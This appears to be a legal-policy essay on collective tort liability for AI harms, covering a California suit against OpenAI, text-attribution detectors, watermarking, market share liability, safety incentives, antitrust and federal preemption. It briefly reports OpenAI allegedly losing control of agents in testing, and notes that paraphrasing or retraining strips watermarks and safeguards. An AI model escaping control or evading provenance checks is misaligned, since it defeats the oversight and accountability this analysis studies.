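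California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November, alleging that they violated the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. He wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. His office argued in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. This argument is close to enterprise liability in the broad sense, but the state is applying it to a single enterprise.

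OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The shared challenge might help OpenAI argue that the problem was hard to prevent, but it does not give California a reason to sue the other labs over an attack in which their models took no part.

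The complaint also suggests that tracing an incident depends heavily on the developer's own records. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The victim of an undisclosed incident might not know whom to sue until a regulator or court obtained the logs.

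### Text of unknown origin

Tracing is harder when someone has only the output, such as a fraudulent email or a printed set of instructions. The writing may still contain clues. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had 34 models from 11 labs write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then gave each text to another model, without a list of candidates or access to the web, and asked which lab's model had written it.

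Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did best, correctly identifying the lab for 99.8 percent of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but only 35 percent of those from the other eight labs. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was right for 59 percent of the first group and 0.2 percent of the second. Even Fable 5.2 rarely identified the exact model, and did so for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

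Some of the mistakes would be serious in a lawsuit. The three best detectors attributed at least 89 percent of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese open-weight models, to Claude. Desai and colleagues think this is consistent with reports of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs and the new model picks up the older one's style. Fable 5.2 had correctly attributed 93 percent of the texts by an earlier version, Kimi K2.5, to Kimi's developer, Moonshot, so a detector can begin to fail to identify a developer's models within a few releases.

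A detector's success rate is therefore not the chance that it is right about a particular text. Suppose the other evidence makes Claude and Kimi K3 equally likely sources of a text. If a detector attributes almost all Claude texts and 89 percent of Kimi K3 texts to Claude, it will be right only about 53 percent of the time when it attributes a text to Claude. Anthropic would then face a lawsuit on evidence only slightly better than chance, and an American plaintiff can sue Anthropic much more easily than Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3.

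*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, a tool for identifying which of five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral or Llama) produced a text. ATLAS adapts a language model separately to each family's writing, then compares how probable each word of the text is under the five adaptations, limiting the influence of any single word. It chose the right family 99.7 percent of the time when it had trained on the same kinds of writing and the same model versions. Accuracy fell to 98 percent on new subject areas, 84 percent on new model versions and 74 percent when both were new.

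The 74 percent figure is probably the most realistic for litigation, since developers often release new versions and a plaintiff cannot choose what kind of text injures her. ATLAS also has to pick one of its five families, so it would misattribute any text from a sixth. Language may be another difficulty, since *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) cites recent evidence that attribution does not always carry over from one language to another.

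Desai and colleagues tested only prose. Their results may not apply to code, because programmers often edit code and combine it with other people's before they use it.

If attribution becomes reliable enough, plaintiffs will have less need for industry-wide liability. If a court accepted evidence that one company's model was 74 percent likely to have written a text, it could treat the source as known, and the plaintiff could bring an ordinary claim. At present, this is most realistic for the three labs whose models' writing is easiest to recognise. Cases in which nobody can identify the source will often involve smaller or foreign developers, which are also the hardest to bring to court.

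### Provenance marks

Developers can make tracing easier by marking what their models produce. *AI Watermarking* (2026) describes the practice as limited but growing, and most common for images. One method attaches a signed record of a file's origin and edits, for which the main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The other method embeds a watermark, a hidden signal in the content itself.

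A signed record is good evidence when a file has one, but its absence proves nothing. Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the record, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a user can also remove it deliberately before posting a file. To discourage this, platforms would have to treat files without records as suspicious, which would only make sense if ordinary photographs and recordings carried records too.

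Watermarks can survive some of this handling, but their detectors produce false alarms. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) compared 12 watermarking methods for images, audio and video. The detectors for one family, TrustMark, reported a mark in 5.9 to 15.3 percent of images that had none. The paper therefore recommends checking for the particular hidden message that a source would have used. Some watermark bits also changed with the type of processor running the software, because the processors converted colours differently, and an expert witness would have to explain this to a jury. If the case involves a cloned voice on the telephone, there may be no recording to test.

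The EU's AI Act requires developers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that they can be detected as artificial. Since 2 December 2026, this duty has covered systems that were on the market before August. As Kazempourradi and colleagues note, the Act does not prescribe a technique or a maximum error rate. A mark could satisfy the duty they describe by showing that an image was made by AI, but not whose AI made it.

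Text watermarks are fragile because they usually depend on word choice. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a detector on watermarked text from two models after another model had paraphrased it. The detector found the watermark in only 35 percent of the texts from one model and 57 percent from the other. It wrongly flagged at most 1.1 percent of innocent paraphrases. Finding a text watermark can therefore be strong evidence against a company, but failing to find one does little to clear it.

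### Modified and open-weight models

Most text watermarks do not work for open-weight models, as *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) explains. A hosted service adds the watermark while it generates the text, but someone running a private copy of the model can leave that step out.

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) addresses this by building the watermark into the model's final layer, so that the model uses certain words more often wherever it runs. In the main tests, on two small and fairly old models, the method detected at least 99 percent of watermarked texts with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. After paraphrasing, it still detected 91 percent from one model and 79 percent from the other. After ordinary further training, the watermark remained fully detectable in news-style text, but the detection rate fell to about 70 percent when the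 model was following a user's instructions, which is how most people use these models.

This method is promising, but it cannot help with the open-weight models that people already have, because it works only if the developer keeps the original, unmarked weights secret. Bakshi and colleagues also acknowledge that their detection score is not a formal statistical test and does not give the probability of error for a particular text.

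Even a perfect watermark would identify only the original developer. If a stranger retrained a downloaded model to remove its safeguards and somebody used the result to make a poison, the original developer could argue that its own version would have refused to help. The neighbour would still have to prove that the developer's carelessness, and not just the stranger's changes, had caused her injury.

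Open-weight developers complicate cases even when they are not defendants, because their models might have been the source. Weinstein's requirement that the cap probably came from one of the defendants was manageable when nearly the whole American industry was in court. In an AI case, the share belonging to developers outside the suit could be large, and nobody can measure it well. A developer may know how many times people have downloaded its model, but not how many copies they have made. A plaintiff could easily lose for lack of figures, which was part of the widow's problem in *Marshall*.

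### Several agents at once

When agents from different companies interact, a plaintiff may know every company involved and still not know which one caused the harm. For example, a patient might become seriously ill after their shopping agent orders a medicine, a pharmacy's agent substitutes another drug, and a courier's agent delays the delivery.

If all three agents made careless mistakes that combined to cause the illness, the difficulty is dividing the harm. The rule for this, in section 433B(2) of the Restatement, developed mainly from water pollution cases. Weinstein explained that a plaintiff must first show that each defendant had helped cause the damage. If nobody could then separate their contributions, judges had held every polluter liable for all of the damage, even without any agreement among them.

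If only one agent, the pharmacy's or the courier's, made the mistake and the records do not show which, the case is closer to that of the quail hunters. The patient would still have to prove that both companies were careless. But she would be suing only the businesses that handled her order, not the whole AI industry, so she would not need Weinstein's theory.

### How alike the models have to be

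Blasting caps from different makers did much the same job in much the same way. Frontier models often respond differently to the same request, and one may refuse where another complies. Courts usually object to this kind of variation by saying that the products are not "fungible". Rostron argues that they have used the word for three different things:

1. Buyers can use one company's product in place of another's.
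2. Nobody can tell the products apart.
3. The products are equally dangerous.

The first two help explain why a plaintiff cannot identify the maker, but he thinks only the third is essential to market share liability. Frontier models satisfy the first fairly well, since a fraudster can ask any of several models to write an email. They satisfy the second only partly, because detectors can recognise text from some labs' models. They generally fail the third, as the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025 suggest.

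Industry-wide liability instead requires that the companies failed to take care in similar ways. The test in the Restatement comment that Weinstein quoted is whether their conduct was "of substantially the same character, creating substantially the same risk of harm". For example, the six developers that never tested long conversations all left out the same precaution, however much their models differ.

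But the second half of the legal test is harder to meet. If five of the models would have explained how to make the poison after a few hours and the sixth would have kept refusing, skipping the safety test created very little risk at the sixth company. The shared omission therefore makes the models alike in the relevant way only if each had the weakness that the safety test would have revealed.

A plaintiff may be able to prove causation more easily for AI than for explosives. Nobody can test a blasting cap after it has exploded, but a developer that has kept an old version of its model can run it again. An expert could run the same long conversations with all six models hundreds of times and count how often each one produced a harmful response. The results would be less useful if a company had deleted the relevant version or changed the filters around it.

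### Rostron's proportional shares

If the models share a weakness but not to the same degree, sales are a poor guide to how much harm each has caused. Rostron proposes "proportional share liability", under which a court could still divide the damages using any reasonable evidence of how much each defendant contributed to the risk. A defendant that had a 20 percent chance of causing the injury would pay 20 percent of the damages. Market share liability is the special case in which the products are equally dangerous.

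He suggests several kinds of evidence. For vaccines, a court could adjust each company's sales by the results of product tests. For asbestos brake pads, experts could assess how dangerous each brand was. For guns, a court could divide the untraced injuries among manufacturers in the same proportions as the injuries that investigators had traced to each one.

Test results seem the most useful of these for AI. Suppose one model handles 60 percent of the relevant requests and gives a dangerous answer 1 percent of the time, while another handles 40 percent and does so 6 percent of the time. The first would give only 20 percent of the dangerous answers and the second 80 percent, even though the first handles more requests.

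If a court used the traced injuries to divide liability for the untraced ones, it would hold developers of hosted models liable for harm that open-weight models had probably caused. Investigators can trace an injury to a hosted model through its logs, but they often can't trace one to an open-weight model, so hosted models would be over-represented among the traced cases.

Rostron accepts that his proposal does not help when only one or a few companies' products have the defect, when the plaintiff has encountered many different kinds of hazardous product, or when other causes might explain the injury. It also fails when nobody knows the product's age, because the court cannot tell which period's figures to use. This last limit could be serious for AI, because developers replace their models every few months or even weeks, and each version may have different weaknesses. A plaintiff with an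 undated text might know which lab's model wrote it but not which version's test results apply.

The proposal has had little success in court, and the Restatement (Third) of Torts recognized its theoretical appeal but doubted that it was feasible. Rostron had a stake in the debate, since he had worked for the Brady Center to Prevent Gun Violence and represented plaintiffs in some of the gun cases he discusses. Still, his main argument, that a rough estimate of each company's contribution can be fairer than no recovery, is not specific to gun cases.

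### A hypothetical $10 million loss

In this hypothetical, malicious software wrecks the machinery at a factory and causes $10 million of damage. Investigators establish that an AI model wrote the software, but not which one. The factory sues four developers, A, B, C and D, and proves that they all carelessly omitted the same test. An expert estimates the chance that each was the source:

| Possible source | Probability |
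|---|---|
| A | 25% |
| B | 15% |
| C | 12% |
| D | 10% |
| Open-weight models whose developers are not in court | 38% |

No single developer is anywhere near 50 percent, so an ordinary claim would fail against each of them. Together they reach 62 percent. That satisfies the threshold Weinstein set in 1972, and his opinion is clear that the remaining 38 percent does not defeat the claim. Each developer must now prove that its model was not the source. (Under Sheiner's stricter standard of 75 to 80 percent, the factory would already have lost.)

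A developer that cannot prove it was not responsible could then owe the full $10 million. The rule worked this way for the hunters in *Summers*, but Weinstein left "appropriate remedies (if any)" for later. If full liability applied, D would owe the entire amount on a 10 percent chance that it was responsible.

Now suppose that A and B kept complete logs and can prove that neither of their models wrote the software, while C and D deleted their logs. C and D account for 22 of the remaining 60 percentage points, so the chance that one of them was the source is 22/60, or about 37 percent. The software more likely than not came from a developer outside the case, but C and D could still owe the full damages.

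When all the suspects are in court, clearing one strengthens the case against the rest. If one of the hunters had proved that the pellet was not his, it would have been certain that the other had fired it. But if there is a large probability that someone outside the court caused the harm, clearing a defendant also strengthens the case against the outsiders, and the combined probability that one of the remaining defendants caused it can fall below 50 percent.

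Weinstein did not say what should happen then, and neither possible result is very satisfactory. The factory may have to pass the 50 percent test only once, before the burden shifts, in which case C and D must pay. Or the jury may have to apply the test to all the evidence, including A's and B's logs, in which case the factory loses against everyone. The second reading probably fits his wording better, since he required plaintiffs to establish this point by a preponderance of the evidence. But it would let C and D, which kept no records, escape liability because A and B kept good ones.

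Several liability avoids this all-or-nothing choice. The amounts depend on whether the court "inflates" the shares, meaning that it raises them until the defendants who remain cover the whole loss:

| Rule | C pays at first | C pays after A and B are cleared | Factory's total recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | Up to $10 million | Up to $10 million | $10 million, then $10 million |
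| Several, inflated shares | $1.94 million | $5.45 million | $10 million, then $10 million |
| Several, uninflated shares | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $6.2 million, then $2.2 million |
| Several, recalculated from the remaining 60 points | $1.2 million | $2 million | $6.2 million, then $3.67 million |

Uninflated shares are the closest to Rostron's approach and the easiest to defend as fair to C. If 100 factories suffered the same loss and all of them sued, C would pay $120 million in total, about the cost of the 12 attacks its model had probably caused. But the factory, which did nothing wrong, could be left $7.8 million short. Recalculating the shares gives the factory a little more and properly accounts for the evidence from A and B, which has raised C's chance of being the source to 20 percent. The 1972 opinion does not help in choosing between these rules, since Weinstein never discussed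 dividing damages by probability or market share.

He also left unclear how a plaintiff should prove the probabilities. He cited legal writing on the use of mathematics at trial, but did not say whether statistics alone would be enough. The estimate for open-weight models is the weakest figure in the factory's case, and the outcome under the 1972 test depends on it. If the expert had put it at 51 percent instead of 38, the four developers' combined probability would have been 49 percent, and they would have owed nothing. Under uninflated several liability, the factory would still have recovered $4.9 million.

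## How collective liability would affect cooperation on safety

The way courts divide a loss also affects how much companies spend on preventing one. Suppose each of five equal-sized firms has a 5 percent chance of causing a $100 million loss this year. Any of them can cut its own chance to 4 percent by spending $0.5 million on a better safety test. The test is worth running because it prevents $1 million of expected damage at half that cost.

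If investigators always trace the loss to the firm that caused it, and that firm pays, the test saves the firm $1 million, so the firm has good reason to run it. The test saves the firm nothing if losses can never be traced and no firm pays. Victims then go unpaid, and firms also lose their financial reason to be careful.

### What sharing the damages does

Suppose the five firms split every loss equally, whoever caused it. A firm that runs the test alone prevents $1 million of expected damage, but four-fifths of the saving goes to its rivals. It keeps $0.2 million, which is less than the $0.5 million the test costs. If all five run the test, each saves $1 million and spends $0.5 million. The table shows one firm's net gain compared with nobody testing.

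| Other firms that run the test | The firm runs it too | The firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$0.3 million | $0 |
| Two | +$0.1 million | +$0.4 million |
| Four | +$0.5 million | +$0.8 million |

A firm is $0.3 million better off if it skips the test, whatever the others do. Firms might therefore break a promise to test unless they had some way to check on one another, such as a shared auditor. Not every firm would need to join, though. If three firms kept an agreement, each would be $0.1 million better off, even with two rivals benefiting without paying for tests. Collective liability gives each firm a financial stake in preventing its rivals' accidents, and this is the best economic argument that it could encourage cooperation.

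The model assumes that the firms can afford to pay, that they care only about average costs, and that victims always sue and win. It also assumes that firms pay whether or not they were careless, which Weinstein's theory does not. A court might well find it careless to skip a $0.5 million test that prevents $1 million of damage. A firm that ran the test could then avoid its whole share of the losses, about $5 million a year, so it would have a strong reason to act alone.

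Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) showed that when the members of a group divide everything they produce, they cannot all receive the full return on their own effort. Lewis Kornhauser and Richard Revesz's *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (1989) found that shared strict liability generally fails to produce the right amount of care, but that joint and several liability for negligence can produce it if courts set the standard of care correctly.

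Weinstein's version would stop working once enough firms were careful. If three of the five firms run the test, each of them has a 4 percent chance of causing a loss, while each of the two careless firms has a 5 percent chance. The chance that an untraced loss came from a careless firm is then 10/22, or about 45 percent. The victim can no longer show that one of the careless firms probably caused it, so those two have no reason to start running the test.

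Rostron's proportional shares avoid this problem if a court can measure each firm's risk. A firm that cuts its chance of causing a loss from 5 to 4 percent would cut its expected payments from $5 million to $4 million, the same reduction as if every loss were traceable. Market share liability would not reduce the firm's payments in this way, because its share of sales stays the same however careful it is. But measuring each firm's risk requires tests that give comparable results across companies, and developers would probably have to design some of those tests together.

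### Whether companies would leave their forums

The main objection to collective liability is that companies would protect themselves by cooperating less. A developer could leave the Frontier Model Forum, keep fewer minutes or refuse to adopt a common standard. If a jailbreak report shared through the Forum's channel puts every member on notice, a company can avoid the notice by not being a member, but it would then be slower to fix the weakness.

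In 2002, defence lawyers Biddle and colleagues warned that courts might treat an association's knowledge as its members' knowledge, which could make industry-wide liability more likely. They told associations to avoid the "aggressive, even gratuitous" assumption of their members' safety obligations, and suggested disclaimers and, for associations that set standards, higher limits on liability insurance.

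A lawyer advising an AI developer today could reasonably say that a joint decision is riskier than a separate one. Weinstein's 1972 opinion can fairly be read to mean that leaving a forum would not help. Under its third route to joint control, the burden of proving causation can also shift to companies that independently follow a poor standard, so a company that left would keep the risk and lose a chance to improve the standard. But few courts have accepted that route, and the Pennsylvania test excludes it.

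Collective liability might lead companies to keep better records of what their models do, since they can use usage logs to clear themselves, but worse records of what their safety staff discuss.

There is little evidence on how associations have responded to liability. The swimming pool institute's bankruptcy shows that lawsuits can threaten an association's existence, but those suits concerned its own negligence. The American chemical industry's safety programme shows how cautious wording that is useful to a company in court can weaken a standard. According to Biddle and colleagues, its guidance to companies included the statement "There are no 'right' answers as to what must be done," which doesn't help an engineer decide how to handle a chemical.

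Other associations kept working on safety after courts or plaintiffs had challenged them. In a 1996 case about AIDS, the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that the American Association of Blood Banks owed a duty of care to people who received transfusions. The judges wrote that the association had "sought and cultivated" responsibility for the safety of blood (quoted in Biddle and colleagues). The association still sets standards for blood banks. The IME was still working on the wording of blasting cap labels nearly forty years after the children sued it.

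Nuclear power is the most encouraging example. Since 1975, American law has required reactor operators to contribute to a common pool if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and reports to them in confidence. The shared pool was probably not the main reason they founded it, since they also feared that another accident would turn regulators and the public against all of them. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about the industry *Hostages of Each Other*. Still, the industry responded to a shared danger by monitoring its members more closely.

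### Agreements on safety and antitrust law

An agreement that solves the problem in the model could lead to an antitrust lawsuit. American courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A safety purpose is not always enough to make an agreement lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the engineers' argument treated competition itself as the problem.

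Joint safety work can also delay safety improvements. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four main American car makers and their trade association over smog controls. The companies had agreed in the 1950s to cooperate on pollution-control research and to share the resulting patents royalty-free. The government alleged that they had used the arrangement to avoid competing, and had agreed on dates before which none of them would install new equipment. They settled later that year without admitting wrongdoing, and the settlement barred them from restraining one another's work on pollution controls.

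The blasting cap families made a similar antitrust claim two months after the government sued, but Weinstein dismissed it in 1970 as too late. The plaintiffs in both cases alleged that an agreement had removed the pressure on companies to be first with a safer product. Antitrust law and industry-wide liability both discourage competitors from agreeing to leave out a safeguard.

Collective liability and antitrust law can conflict when companies agree to be more careful. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman had said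 that OpenAI would not wait for one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the people allegedly harmed are paying subscribers.

Developers could therefore face an antitrust suit for agreeing on a safety limit, and a tort suit over the harm that follows if they don't agree on one. The tort risk is smaller than it sounds, because tort law requires each company to take reasonable care, which it can often do without consulting its rivals. The conflict is more serious when a precaution works only if everyone takes it. A developer that delays a dangerous model may lose customers without preventing any harm if a competitor releases a similar one the next week. The capability limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November are meant to address this kind of problem.

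AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they can coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of contributors whether a coordinated slowdown is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

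Companies have less official guidance than they used to. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The American Action Forum, a think tank, quotes the agencies as saying the guidelines failed to address technologies such as AI. In February 2026, the agencies asked for public comments on a replacement, including on how competitors may share information, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026).

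Companies can ask the agencies about a specific plan, but an answer often takes months. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that this is too slow for urgent safety work, and that a federal law protecting registered research ventures will generally not help because AI safety research moves too quickly for formal contracts. This uncertainty may already have affected testing. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only released models. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may discourage tests of unreleased models, where an outside tester could prevent the most harm.

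The analysis published on the legal website Lawfare proposes new guidance or a safe harbour modelled on the antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. A House draft from June 2026 would extend the cybersecurity law that contains this exemption, along with the exemption itself, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also looks for ways to allow joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources while keeping the main principles of competition law.

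A narrow exemption of this kind seems easier to justify than the one the companies requested, because sharing a jailbreak or testing a rival's model does little to reduce competition, while a joint slowdown reduces it by design. But an antitrust exemption would not protect companies from tort claims. It might even help plaintiffs, because companies that felt safe making joint decisions would write more of them down.

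### Safe harbours for following a standard

Legislators could protect companies that follow an approved standard from tort liability. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) calls this approach the "carrot" and ordinary tort liability the "stick". Companies would receive immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and public disclosure. California's SB 813, proposed in 2025, would have shielded AI developers that complied with third-party standards, even ones that were not part of any law (*We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, AI Frontiers, 2025).

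A safe harbour would remove much of the reason to leave a forum, because firms would gain protection by adopting the common standard. Its effect on safety depends on what the standard requires. If the approved standard includes the $0.5 million test, each of the five firms will run it to gain immunity. If the standard omits the test, running it saves a firm nothing, just as when nobody can trace the loss.

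This would reverse the principle of *The T. J. Hooper*, that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A similar change was recently proposed for the car industry. Under current federal law, meeting a federal vehicle safety standard does not exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability. A draft amendment by Representative Brian Mast (2026) would exempt manufacturers that meet the standard from claims that they failed to exceed it. But a government agency writes those standards, whereas AI companies would be setting the limits of their own liability if they wrote the standard that protected them.

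The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, has a safe harbour for auditors but not for developers. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safeguards. These organisations would be immune from suits over catastrophic risks in the models they assess (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026, text from Trahan's office). The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence.

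The immunity would probably encourage more organisations to become auditors, since a single catastrophe could bankrupt a small one. It would also remove one possible defendant when several developers have relied on the same inadequate audit, though the government could still revoke the auditor's licence. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. An auditor would therefore have less protection if sued by one person who was poisoned than if sued by the victims of a disaster.

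### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

Haykel's third approach, the "net", would pay victims quickly, regardless of fault. A fund financed by the whole industry would also solve the identification problem, because a victim would only have to show that an AI system had caused the harm. The United States already has a fund for injuries from childhood vaccines. It is funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents, and families do not have to prove that a manufacturer was careless.

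As in the model, a fund would weaken each firm's incentive to test. If the five firms pay equal contributions that rise and fall with total losses, a firm that runs the test alone saves only $0.2 million, or nothing if the contributions are fixed in advance. A fund could restore the incentive by charging riskier developers more, but its managers would need the same comparable tests as a court using Rostron's method.

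Compulsory insurance could provide this incentive privately. An insurer that knew what the test achieved could reduce a firm's premium by up to $1 million for running it. Insurance would also help when a company causes more damage than it can pay for, a possibility the model excludes. A firm with $20 million in assets has little financial reason to distinguish between a $100 million loss and a $1 billion one, because either would bankrupt it.

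But liability insurance pays only when the insured developer is liable. If the victim cannot identify the responsible developer and the law does not allow a collective claim, no insurer has to pay. Insurers would also have few past catastrophes from which to calculate premiums. A fund and compulsory insurance would work better together, with insurance covering harm traced to a particular developer and the fund covering the rest.

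Either would change what companies have to fear from their own records. Victims claiming from a no-fault fund would have no reason to search for the minutes of a safety meeting, so companies could speak more freely in their forums. But the public might learn less about what went wrong, unless the fund had its own investigators.

### Federal override of state law

Most tort law is state law, so Congress could settle the question of industry-wide liability by overriding it, though the main AI bills of 2026 would not go that far. In 2025, AI Frontiers published an argument for federal rules on the grounds that judges lack the technical knowledge to make such important decisions and that companies would struggle with dozens of different state regimes. Weinstein had a similar concern about uniformity in 1974.

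The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: public disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office says this clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The bill exempts "generally applicable laws" that do not target AI developers. It does not mention tort law, but ordinary negligence law seems to fit that description.

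Developers might still argue that some tort claims are barred. The bill forbids any state "order, or other requirement" in the three areas, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the US Supreme Court held that "requirements" in a medical device law included tort duties. A claim that a company should have disclosed a test result would be more vulnerable to this argument than a claim that it should have run a longer test. If a state court created a form of collective liability only for AI developers, that rule might also be barred because it would not be generally applicable.

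Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would override state laws on the same three subjects but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the bill "preserves the role of state common law on liability" (full statement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic has promised to rewrite the override wording, which it admitted was not precise enough.

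However, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the draft would prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. A plaintiff could perhaps win damages after a disaster, but not a court order suspending the model beforehand to try to prevent it.

The two bills would also affect a claim of joint control differently. Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days. Companies that met them could argue, as the DES makers did, that the government had set the standard. Hashim points out that Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department decide what counts as a safe model. Developers would keep more control over their own safeguards, so a plaintiff could more easily argue that any common weakness was their decision.
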